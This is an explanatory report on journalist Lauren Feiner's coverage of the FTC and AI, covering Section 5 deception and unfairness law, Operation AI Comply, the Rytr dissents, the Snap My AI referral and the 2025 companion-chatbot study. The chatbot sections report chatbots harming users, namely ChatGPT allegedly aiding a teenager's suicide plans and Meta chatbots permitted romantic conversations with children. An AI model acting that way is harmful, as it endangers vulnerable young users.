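# Lauren Feiner's reporting on the Federal Trade Commission and AI

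## Who is Lauren Feiner, and what can the FTC do about AI?

Lauren Feiner is a Washington journalist who covers technology policy for The Verge, a US technology news site. She regularly reports on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct and enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. The United States has no general law on AI, so the FTC deals with AI products mostly through a 1938 law that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Lina Khan led the agency under President Biden, and Andrew Ferguson took over as chair in January 2025.

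### Feiner's reporting

Feiner joined CNBC in 2018 as a general-assignment technology reporter, and The Verge hired her in January 2024, according to Roush (2024), in *The Verge hires Feiner as senior policy reporter*. On her author page, Feiner lists what she covered at CNBC: the Google search antitrust trial, industry lobbying, Supreme Court cases on technology, and efforts to pass new laws on privacy, antitrust and content moderation. Her beat at The Verge is much the same, covering Congress, regulators and the courts when they deal with the technology industry.

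Much of her output is short posts, each a headline and a paragraph or so, which often pass on another outlet's report, a court filing or an agency's statement. During the FTC's antitrust trial against Meta in May 2025, Feiner wrote one for each new development in the testimony. These posts are good evidence that something happened and of how the parties responded, but they seldom contain more than that. Her full articles sometimes contain new reporting. For an article on the FTC's investigation of Microsoft, Feiner (2026) got unpublished details of the agency's demands from an anonymous industry source and interviewed William Kovacic, a former FTC chair.

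Between July 2025 and June 2026 at least five pieces with Feiner's byline bear on the FTC and AI:

- July 2025: *Breaking down Trump's big gift to the AI industry*, by Feiner, Justine Calma and two others, on the administration's AI Action Plan.
- September 2025: Feiner's *FTC orders AI companies to hand over info about chatbots' impact*, a full article on the agency's study of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, confidant or partner.
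- May 2026: a short post in which Feiner reported the FTC's reminder to more than a dozen companies that it could soon enforce the Take It Down Act, a law on nonconsensual intimate images.
- May 2026: *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, a full article on the same law.
- 1 June 2026: *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, the full article on the FTC's questions about Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses.

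Sheena Vasani wrote The Verge's story on Operation AI Comply, the FTC's 2024 sweep against deceptive uses of AI. Two other pieces may be Feiner's, but their bylines are unconfirmed. One is a short Verge post from January 2025, *The FTC is referring a complaint over Snap's AI chatbot*. The other is an April 2023 CNBC article, republished by NBC Bay Area, on a warning from four federal agencies that existing law covers AI. There is no known piece by Feiner on the FTC's 2024 rule against impersonation fraud.

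### The commission and its mandate

The FTC has seats for five commissioners, who serve staggered seven-year terms, according to the legal treatise *Civil Government Enforcement*. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and the president picks one as chair. The chair directs the staff, but the commissioners vote on whether to bring a case. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, as Godoy (2026) explains in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*.

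That cap limits the majority party, but it does not require a president to fill the other seats. President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in 2025. A lower court reinstated one of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, but she lost her job again almost immediately when an appeals court granted the administration an emergency stay. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove FTC members at will, as MediaPost reported in *SCOTUS* (2026). In the Microsoft article, Feiner noted that the two Republicans then on the commission could quietly close an investigation, with no minority commissioner to object or tell the public. Chris Mufarrige, who leads the agency's consumer-protection work and would be the third Republican commissioner, had a Senate hearing scheduled for 1 December 2026 on his nomination to a vacant seat.

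Congress created the FTC in 1914 to prevent unfair methods of competition. It added the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in 1938 and gave the agency power to write industry-wide rules in 1975, according to the FTC's own history. The 1938 ban is now in Section 5 of the FTC Act and applies to AI products as it does to other products. At the April 2023 announcement, Khan said there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Section 5's generality also limits the FTC, because the law sets no safety standard for AI and requires no licence or test before a launch. The agency therefore usually acts after a product is on sale.

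Some narrower statutes add to the FTC's authority. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove a nonconsensual intimate image. The FTC's authority also has limits. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) lists banks, federal credit unions and common carriers among the businesses outside its general power to investigate, and the FTC Act defines a corporation as a body organized for profit.

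### Deception and unfairness

A practice breaks Section 5 if it is deceptive or if it is unfair. The FTC need not prove both.

The definition of deception comes from a policy statement, a document in which the agency explains how it reads the law it enforces. A policy statement is not itself a binding rule, though courts have largely adopted this one. It has three elements:

- **A misleading claim, omission or practice.** It must be likely to mislead. The FTC need not produce a customer who fell for it, or prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.
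- **A reasonable consumer.** The test is how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would take the message, so a wild misreading by one buyer does not count.
- **Materiality.** The point must matter to people's choices, such as whether to buy the product or how to use it.

AI washing means making false or unsupported marketing claims about what an AI product does or whether it uses AI at all. Suppose a company sells a phone app as an "AI doctor" that diagnoses illness as well as a physician does, but has never tested it. An ordinary buyer would assume the company had some evidence for this performance claim. The claim is material because it is the reason to pay for the app and perhaps to skip a visit to the clinic. Small print calling the app "informational" would not necessarily keep the advertisement from misleading buyers, who take their impression from the whole ad.

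Congress itself wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act, in amendments of 1994. It too has three elements:

- **Substantial injury.** The practice must cause it or be likely to cause it.
- **No reasonable way for consumers to avoid it.** A risk that buyers can see and sidestep will generally fail here.
- **No outweighing benefit.** The FTC has to set the injury against what consumers or competition gain from the practice.

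Now suppose the company drops the claim about physicians, but the app sometimes recommends dangerous doses. The injury could be grave, and a patient has no way to tell a bad dose from a good one. The last element is harder to prove, because the app may also give useful advice to people who cannot afford a doctor, and the FTC would have to show that this benefit does not outweigh the harm. A deception case is usually simpler to build, because the agency can compare the company's claims with the evidence the company had.

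### The FTC's legal tools

The 6(b) order, named for a section of the FTC Act, is the mildest of the FTC's compulsory tools. It requires a company to answer written questions about its business and practices. The FTC can send these orders to a group of companies for a study with no specific law-enforcement purpose, and it can publish parts of what it learns. Recipients may petition to limit or quash an order, but a company that ignores a notice of default owes a penalty for each day it fails to comply after a thirty-day grace period.

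Feiner drew this distinction in the September 2025 article, describing the chatbot inquiry as "a study, rather than an enforcement action" and adding that the FTC could open an enforcement probe if it found reason to. The two are less separate than these labels suggest, because in the resolution behind those orders, the FTC (2025) authorized "any and all compulsory process" and cited Section 6 as well as its powers to issue subpoenas and investigative demands.

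The FTC opens an investigation when it suspects a violation, and normally keeps it private. In consumer-protection cases it uses civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas but can require written answers and physical objects as well as documents and testimony. The Microsoft investigation gives an idea of the burden, although it concerns competition, not consumer protection. The FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's rivals, and Feiner reported that they generally ran to more than 15 pages and over 15 questions, many with extensive sub-parts. Once the staff have the answers, they decide whether to recommend a complaint.

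The commissioners can issue a complaint, which is a formal accusation, when they have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law. That standard requires much less than proof. They can take the case to an administrative law judge inside the agency. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the full commission, and a company that loses there can appeal to a federal appeals court. Alternatively, the FTC can sue in federal district court for an injunction, an order to stop the conduct.

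A company can settle by accepting a consent order, in which it agrees to stated conduct and gives up its right to judicial review, usually without admitting wrongdoing. The commission then takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make the order final. The FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) opened the comment period for a proposed order against DoNotPay, which had marketed its service as "the world's first robot lawyer."

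Consent orders are quick, but they bind only the companies that sign them. The FTC can seek penalties from others who knowingly repeat a practice, but only if it condemned that practice in a litigated case. A settlement with one seller of AI software therefore warns the seller's competitors without exposing them to penalties.

The FTC must refer a case to the Justice Department when a company has violated a settlement or when the agency wants civil penalties, as Bloomberg Law explained in *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025). The Justice Department then decides whether to file the complaint in court, so a referral is neither a lawsuit nor a finding of guilt. When the FTC announced a referral about TikTok and children's privacy in June 2024, Feiner noted in a short post that the agency does not usually make referrals public. In January 2025, the FTC announced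 another, about Snap's chatbot, My AI, in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025). A review of Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement had led the agency to the chatbot.

Unlike all of these, a rule applies to everyone in advance. The FTC defines a specific practice as unfair or deceptive, and anyone who engages in it afterwards breaks the rule. Rules take time because the agency must first have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and it must offer informal hearings with limited rights of cross-examination.

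A policy statement takes much less work and has much less force. The FTC issued one on AI in the days after the Supreme Court's Slaughter ruling. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) reports that the commission asserted in the statement that Section 5 could override certain state AI laws, but acknowledged that the FTC Act does not expressly say so. Courts would have to agree with that reading before it displaced a state law.

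### When the FTC can obtain money

A first violation of Section 5 carries no fine. For years the FTC got around this by suing in federal court for an injunction and asking the judge to order refunds as well. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 2021, when it held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the injunction provision does not allow courts to award money.

A company can agree to pay as part of a settlement, as DoNotPay did with $193,000. If the company fights and loses before the commission, the FTC can sue for consumer redress, which is money for the people harmed, but only after all appeals have ended. It must then also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that violates a final order can face civil penalties for each violation, which punish the company rather than repay its customers.

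A rule makes it much easier for the FTC to get money from violators. The agency can seek redress for anyone injured by a violation, regardless of what the violator knew. It can also seek civil penalties if the violator knew or should have known that the rule prohibited the conduct. This was a large part of the appeal of the 2024 impersonation rule, which covers scammers who pose as businesses or government agencies. The rule lets the agency go directly to federal court to recover the proceeds, as The Record reported in *FTC wants to crack down on AI impersonation of individuals*.

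The right tool for dealing with the imaginary AI doctor depends on what the FTC knows and what the company has done. If the agency knows only that such apps are spreading, it can send 6(b) orders to ten of their makers asking how they test their diagnoses. If patients report that one app misses heart attacks, it can demand that company's test records. If there are no records, the commissioners can vote for a complaint alleging that the company's claim is deceptive, and the company may well accept a consent order that bars the claim and requires refunds for subscribers. If the company repeats the claim a year later, the FTC can refer the matter to the Justice Department for civil penalties. If an app poses as a real hospital's service, it falls under the impersonation rule, and the FTC can immediately sue to recover customers' money. The FTC would have the most difficulty acting against an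 app whose maker honestly advertises its error rate. It could not allege deception, so it would have to prove that the injuries are substantial, that patients could not reasonably have avoided them, and that cheap medical advice was not worth the risk.

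## How did the FTC under Lina Khan treat AI fraud and false claims about AI?

On 25 April 2023, Khan and senior officials from three other federal agencies announced that the laws they already enforced applied to AI. Their main concern was discrimination. In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues warned that software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan can reproduce bias in its underlying data, and that sometimes even its developer cannot tell whether it is fair. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already told lenders that they could not excuse a violation by claiming that their credit software was too complex or too new.

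The FTC's part of the joint statement covered more than discrimination. The agency had warned companies that they might violate the FTC Act by making claims about AI that they could not substantiate, or by deploying AI before taking steps to assess and reduce its risks. It had also forced some firms to destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. The statement added no new obligations, and the four agencies noted that it was not enforceable.

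Khan made her "no AI exemption" remark at the press conference that day, where she also put companies "on notice" about systems that "bolster fraud". She also said the FTC was ready to hold companies to their claims about what their AI can do, according to the CNBC article on NBC Bay Area's site.

### The impersonation rule

In February 2024 the FTC finalized a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. According to *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024), it was the agency's first brand-new rule against an unfair or deceptive practice since 1980. The commission, which then had only three members, all Democrats, approved it 3-0. The rule took effect on 1 April 2024, more than two years after the FTC first asked for comments on the idea.

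The rule bans pretending to be a government agency or a business, and falsely implying a connection with one. The FTC's examples include a scammer who puts a government seal on a letter, sends email from a misspelled version of a company's web address, or phones claiming to be "from the Clerk's Office" of a court. Consumers reported losing $2.7 billion to imposter scams in 2023. The FTC can now sue such scammers directly for refunds and civil penalties.

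The rule applies whether or not the scammer uses AI, but Khan cited AI as a reason for stronger protection. Chatbots can write phishing emails tailored to a victim's social media posts, and voice-cloning tools can imitate a relative who urgently needs money. The rule covers a scammer who uses a cloned voice to impersonate the victim's bank, but not one who clones a grandchild's voice, because it only covers impersonation of governments and businesses.

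To close this gap, the FTC proposed an extension the day it finalized the rule. One part would ban impersonating individuals. The Verge's *The FTC is trying to help victims of impersonation scams* (2024), whose byline is unconfirmed, gave fake Elon Musks on X and fake celebrities in YouTube ads as examples of what the agency could then pursue.

The other part would make companies liable for supplying goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, will be used for impersonation. Khan's example was a developer who makes software designed to generate deepfakes of tax officials and should have known that scammers would use it. A 2022 draft of the rule did not require such knowledge. Ferguson recounted in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that commenters objected that the draft would punish "unwitting third-party providers", so the FTC cut the clause and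 added a knowledge requirement to the new proposal. Comments on the extension closed on 30 April 2024, and it was still a proposal that September.

### Operation AI Comply

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had joined the commission by then. They voted with the three Democrats on four of the cases and against them on the fifth.

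The four unanimous cases were about companies that had allegedly lied to their own customers. DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer" company, told people that they could "sue for assault without a lawyer". It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only the customer's email address. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's, and had not hired any lawyers. Its website attributed a glowing quotation to the *Los Angeles Times* that actually came from a high-school student's opinion piece, on a blog that the newspaper hosts for young people.

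The FTC treated DoNotPay's claims about its legal service as straightforward deception. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It may no longer claim that its service can replace a professional unless it has evidence.

Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine all sold online stores that were supposed to earn money for their buyers with the help of AI:

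- **Ascend Ecom** charged tens of thousands of dollars to open a store on a site such as Amazon or Walmart, and required customers to spend tens of thousands more on inventory. It promised a five-figure monthly income by the second year.
- **Ecommerce Empire Builders** charged up to $35,000 for a store and nearly $2,000 for training. Its advertisements promised $10,000 a month.
- **FBA Machine** offered a "7-figure business" and guaranteed refunds to customers who did not make back their investment. Its owner had previously run the scheme as Passive Scaling, and changed the name after customers sought refunds and sued. The FTC had brought this case in June and included it in the September announcement.

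The FTC alleged that buyers rarely or never earned the promised income. The cases centered on false claims about earnings, and AI was mostly a sales pitch, so the agency could have brought much the same cases against sellers who had never mentioned AI.

That also made it easier to recover money, because the sellers had allegedly broken an FTC rule as well as Section 5. According to *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), the FTC sued Ascend under Section 5, the Business Opportunity Rule (an existing FTC rule on the sale of ready-made businesses), and a law that protects customers' right to post reviews. It used the same three grounds against Ecommerce Empire Builders.

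Both companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) required the owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders to give up a rental property, financial accounts and four Rolex watches. Both settlements forbid the defendants from falsely claiming that a product will use AI to increase revenue.

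A federal court in New Jersey approved FBA Machine's settlement on 30 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States District Court issued ruling in Federal Trade Commission lawsuit*. Mondaq's *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme* put the judgment at more than $15.7 million.

| Case | Vote to bring it | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | 5-0 | $193,000 | FTC order, final in January 2025 |
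| Ascend Ecom | 5-0 | $25 million judgment, partly suspended | Court order in August 2025, with a permanent ban on selling business opportunities |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | 5-0 | $9.8 million judgment, partly suspended | Court order in May 2025, with the same ban |
| FBA Machine | 5-0 | Judgment of more than $15.7 million, partly suspended | Court order in July 2025, with the same ban |
| Rytr | 3-2 | None | FTC order, final in December 2024 and set aside a year later |

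Customers will get back less than the full amount of the three large judgments. The courts suspended part of each one because the defendants said they could not pay in full, though they will owe the whole sum if they lied about their finances. All three settlements came after Ferguson became chair, and the FTC approved those with Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders 3-0, so the change of leadership did not stop Khan's cases against AI-themed business schemes.

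### Rytr and the unfairness test

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 templates, for anything from emails to story plots. From April 2021, one template wrote testimonials and reviews. A user entered some keywords or a product's name, chose a tone, and received up to three drafts. For $29 a month, subscribers could generate unlimited text. The FTC alleged that 24 subscribers had each produced more than 10,000 reviews, and that the drafts contained specific details the user had never supplied, such as a dog shampoo's effect on shedding.

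The FTC did not accuse Rytr of telling its customers anything false, as it had DoNotPay. Instead, according to the Federal Register (2024) notice on the settlement, the majority charged that offering the review tool was an unfair practice and that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people.

Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The majority argued that the tool was likely to fill the market with fake reviews, which mislead shoppers and take sales from honest businesses. Shoppers could hardly protect themselves, because the reviews were "detailed and genuine-sounding". The majority also held that the tool had little or no legitimate use, so its benefits did not outweigh the harm.

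Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, disputed the majority's claims that Rytr's review generator caused injury and lacked benefits. The FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted, and she argued that unfairness "requires proof—not speculation—of harm." The majority had assumed that users would post the drafts unread, but she asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it intended that.

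Holyoak also saw several benefits that the majority had ignored. The tool saved time, and it might have led people to write honest reviews they would otherwise not have written. Even an inaccurate draft could be useful, because someone who read the line about shedding might remember that their dog had in fact started to shed more, and change the review to warn other buyers.

The majority had the better argument on injury. The law covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" harm, so the FTC did not have to find that anyone had posted a review. It is also hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate 10,000 reviews. Holyoak herself acknowledged in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts in the complaint would probably have been fake if anyone had used them.

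Holyoak was right about the benefits. Some customers very likely used the tool to write honest reviews, and the test calls for weighing such benefits rather than denying them. The majority could have conceded that some customers were honest and argued that the harm from fake reviews outweighed the benefit of honest ones. That might also have led to a narrower remedy, such as a limit on how many reviews each subscriber could generate. Instead, the order banned Rytr from selling any review-generating service for 20 years.

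### Is a toolmaker responsible for its users' lies?

Ferguson's dissent dealt with the deception charge. The "means and instrumentalities" doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labeled its products as wool. The company argued that it had fooled nobody, since the shops that bought the clothes knew the truth. The Court held it responsible because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

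The FTC later used the doctrine against companies that made punch boards for illegal lotteries and against pyramid scheme organizers who gave recruits misleading sales material. In Ferguson's view, it had traditionally applied only if the product was inherently deceptive or had no lawful use, or if the supplier had made false statements that others repeated. Rytr's tool could write honest reviews as well as fake ones, and Rytr had made no false statements. If the mere possibility of misuse were enough, he argued, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would be breaking the law too.

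Ferguson accepted that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable, but only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. A court once held a clockmaker liable on this basis because it had licensed its name to a seller, knew the seller was using the name to deceive buyers, and did nothing. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew what its users did with their drafts.

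This objection is strong, especially because Khan's FTC had accepted the same principle in February, when it limited its proposal on impersonation tools to suppliers who knew or should have known about the misuse. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because a pencil does not invent details about a product and Rytr's template was made specifically to write reviews. Ferguson replied that users could correct a first draft, but this is more plausible for someone writing one review than for someone generating thousands. The FTC might have had a better case if it had argued that users generating so many reviews gave Rytr reason to know about the fakes.

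Ferguson also thought it was too early for the FTC to move aggressively against a technology that neither its critics nor its supporters really understood. He added that the case threatened free speech, because the same theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word on the grounds that someone might use it to write a fake review.

No court ruled on any of these arguments. Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong*, and the order became final in December 2024, according to GALA's *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action*. Holyoak had warned in her dissent that a settlement lets the FTC advance a legal theory that a judge might reject, and that other companies may change their behavior anyway for fear of being next. In December 2025 the commission, by then under Ferguson, set the order aside, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates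 Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported.

### Why Ferguson supported the DoNotPay case

On the day he dissented in Rytr, Ferguson wrote that he was "happy to vote" for the complaint against DoNotPay. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he called it a great example of how the FTC should act against businesses that deceive people about their AI. DoNotPay had itself made false claims about its own product, and its customers had paid for legal documents that could prove inadequate in court.

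Ferguson stressed that this was not "the regulation of AI qua AI", a power Congress had not given the FTC. His position is closer to Khan's than the Rytr dispute might suggest, because her "no AI exemption" also meant that AI companies must follow the same law as everyone else. They disagreed about how far that law reaches when a company sells a tool that someone else might use to lie.

Ferguson also distanced himself from the State Bar of California, which had accused DoNotPay of practicing law without a license. He doubted that the public would benefit from aggressive efforts to protect lawyers' monopoly if a company's software gave accurate legal advice, or if the company honestly advertised a less capable product.

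## What did the FTC ask the makers of companion chatbots?

On 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump's inauguration, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department. Snap runs Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers. It added My AI in 2023, using OpenAI's technology, to suggest recipes, things to watch and travel plans. The FTC alleged that the chatbot had caused "risks and harms" to young users but did not say what they were, and it kept the complaint confidential.

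### The complaint against Snap

The 2014 settlement that led the FTC to My AI was over claims that Snap had deceived users about whether their messages disappeared, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Snapchat referred to Justice Department for 'risks and harms'*. It did not involve AI. The FTC's investigation also covered other possible violations of the FTC Act. Bloomberg Law described the result as a potential children's-privacy suit, but the complaint must have relied at least partly on Section 5, because Ferguson objected to his colleagues' reading of that section.

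All three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral. The two Republicans, Ferguson and Holyoak, were absent from the closed meeting, and the FTC recorded the vote to publish its statement as 3-0-2. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, called the meeting "farcical" and the complaint an "affront to the Constitution". He argued that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. He may have meant that a chatbot's replies are speech that the government cannot punish, but he did not explain, saying he could not analyze a confidential complaint in public. He promised a fuller statement if the Justice Department filed it.

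Snap raised the First Amendment too. In the Los Angeles Times article *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users*, a Snap spokesperson said that the complaint "fails to identify any tangible harm" and that it didn't account for the company's safety measures. People outside the government and Snap can't judge either side's claims without seeing the complaint.

*The FTC is referring a complaint over Snap's AI chatbot*, a short Verge post whose byline is unconfirmed, mentioned the 2014 settlement and Snap's denial, and noted that the details of the complaint were unknown. It did not mention Ferguson's opposition, an important omission because Trump had already chosen him to lead the agency.

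In a September 2025 television interview, Commissioner Slaughter said of the Snap complaint, "The public does not know what has happened to that complaint." The Justice Department did not immediately respond to questions and Snap declined to comment, according to CNBC's *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint*. There is still no known court filing, and Ferguson has not had to publish his promised statement.

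### The September 2025 study

Six days after Slaughter's interview, the FTC announced it was sending 6(b) orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission had only three members by then, all Republicans, and they approved the study 3-0. In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak said she had already been encouraging her colleagues to study how companion chatbots affect young people's mental health and social lives.

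The commissioners gave their reasons in the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*. They cited press reports that some companies had released companion chatbots without adequately checking the risks to children. A chatbot might explain to a child how to do something violent or illegal, or take part in obscene role-play. Children might also confide in a chatbot as they would in a friend, and the company could then sell what they said. The commissioners also wrote in the resolution that the FTC must give AI "room to innovate".

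Each company had 45 days to answer 23 numbered items, and one of its officials had to swear to the answers. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines a companion broadly enough to cover any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, professional advice or entertainment. The definition therefore includes general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT as well as services like Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters.

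The FTC asked for each product's monthly revenue since January 2022, broken down by users' age. It also asked whether the company had linked its income to the amount of time people spent chatting, and what it had done to make chats longer or more frequent. The FTC wanted the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of time spent. The median alone would not reveal a small group of teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

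The FTC also wanted to know which characters young people liked, so companies that offered characters had to name them all and list the 100 most popular in each age group. For the top 25, the FTC asked for the system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a chatbot behaves. It also asked how each company had decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations, and how common these were among minors.

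The questions on testing were the most demanding. For the first release of a product and for every significant update, the FTC asked:

- which harms the company had looked for, and what it measured to decide whether the product was ready
- which safeguards it had considered, whether it had adopted them, and if not, why not
- the job title and expertise of whoever had approved the release.

Companies had to give a similar account of their monitoring and safeguards after release, including any safeguards they had removed. The FTC also demanded documents about concerns employees had raised. Holyoak had been troubled by reports that staff at some companies had warned that their employers were not doing enough to protect young users.

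The FTC asked companies about every age-checking method they had used or considered, and what happened when a user's messages suggested that the user was a child. It also asked for monthly counts of complaints involving minors, and anonymized copies of complaints.

In its questions about disclosures, the FTC asked what companies had told users and parents about accuracy, risks and suitable ages. It also asked about claims regarding characters that posed as licensed professionals, and whether anyone had paid for a chatbot's recommendations. The FTC also asked what companies inferred from conversations, how long they kept the data, whether a parent could have it deleted, and who could buy it.

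Many of the answers would be useful in a Section 5 case. If a company advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers when its own research had found otherwise, that would support a deception case. If a company had rejected a cheap and effective safeguard, that would support a charge of unfairness, because the company could have prevented the injury without giving up the product's benefits. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explained that the FTC does not use the answers to a 6(b) study for law enforcement, but that such studies can influence which cases it brings later. The studies usually end in a staff report.

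That report may not identify which company did what, because the FTC (2025) promised in a letter accompanying the orders to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously.

### How Feiner reported the study

Feiner wrote in her second paragraph that the orders were part of a study. She reported the deadline, the vote, and three of the FTC's topics: how the companies made money from their companions, how they planned to keep their users, and how they tried to reduce harm. She quoted a line from Ferguson's statement about considering the effects on children while keeping the United States "a global leader" in the industry. She also quoted Commissioner Mark Meador, who said that chatbots "are products like any other" and that their makers must obey consumer-protection law.

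Feiner cited two deaths that *The New York Times* had reported. A 16-year-old in California had discussed his suicide plans with ChatGPT, which gave advice that appeared to help him carry them out. A 14-year-old in Florida had died by suicide after using a Character.AI companion. Feiner also noted that California's assembly had recently passed a bill that would set safety standards for chatbots and make their developers liable. By June 2026, California was one of at least seven states with specific limits on how chatbots may interact with minors.

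Only two companies gave Feiner comments, which she added a day after the FTC's announcement. Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, pointed to a separate version for under-18s and a feature that gives parents information. Snap spokesperson Monique Bellamy said the company had "rigorous safety and privacy processes" and was "transparent and clear" about My AI's limitations. Snap had used the same words in January to answer the FTC's complaint.

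Feiner ended by explaining how the study could lead to enforcement. She quoted Meador as saying that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if later, targeted law-enforcement inquiries showed a violation, which meant the study would not by itself produce a case.

*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) is harsher than those extracts suggest. It begins with the death of the California teenager, Adam Raine, and the allegation that ChatGPT had encouraged him. It also cites press reports that Meta's internal guidance had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Feiner left this out, although Meta was one of the companies the FTC was studying.

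The Associated Press reported more about the companies and less about the FTC than Feiner did. Ortutay (2025), in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*, reported that relatives of both teenagers had sued, and that OpenAI and Meta had announced new protections for teenagers earlier that month. OpenAI planned to let parents link their accounts to their child's and be alerted if the child seemed to be in acute distress. Meta was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers. Feiner mentioned neither the lawsuits nor these changes, which are relevant to whether the companies were already dealing with the problem.

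Feiner's article is the better guide to what the FTC was doing. Ortutay did not report the vote, the deadline or the possibility of enforcement, and called the FTC's orders "letters", which makes them sound optional. Neither reporter mentioned the January referral. It would have helped readers to know that the FTC had already found "reason to believe" that Snap, one of the seven companies, was breaking the law, and that the chair who was now studying Snap had opposed that complaint.

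### What has happened since

The FTC has not published its findings, and the study has led to no known case against any of the seven companies. Ferguson told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) in June that he expects to release the report in 2027. He said that 6(b) studies usually take about five years, and that the FTC had chosen only a few companies so that the report would not be outdated when it was released. The companies were cooperating and had begun to send data.

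Ferguson also told MLex that he did not want to "learn about the market through enforcement." He wanted to understand how chatbots work, then find out what consumers expect of them, and only then bring cases under established law. Knowing what consumers expect would help the FTC judge whether a company's claims were false.

This plan works better for deception cases than for the dangers the commissioners described in their resolution. A chatbot can encourage a child to self-harm even if its developer has never made a false claim about it. The FTC would then have to prove unfairness, which would require evidence of injury and of what safeguards would have cost. It could get such evidence through its questions about testing, but children may be hurt while it waits. By the time of the interview, families had filed at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies.

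States have moved faster than the FTC. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and Ferguson said he had "respect for that". *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October under their own consumer-protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. On 30 September, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers. Anthropic was not part of the chatbot study, and it is unclear whether the investigation covers companion chatbots.

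Character Technologies, one of the seven companies, may soon have a new owner. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled several lawsuits over suicide and self-harm in 2026, then filed for bankruptcy in October. It planned to auction its users' chats along with their accounts. Attorneys general from 42 states and territories objected, according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). More than 2.1 million of the 21 million US accounts belonged to minors, and some users had discussed suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters.

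This was close to the FTC's earlier concern that companies might sell what children told chatbots in confidence. On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million and said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The buyer will receive adults' chat histories if the bankruptcy court approves the sale, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court plans to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

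### Older users

The FTC called the elderly a vulnerable group in its resolution, but its order grouped together everyone aged 25 or over. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, objected to this in February 2026. In their letter for the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), they asked Ferguson to also examine the effects of chatbots on older people and people with disabilities.

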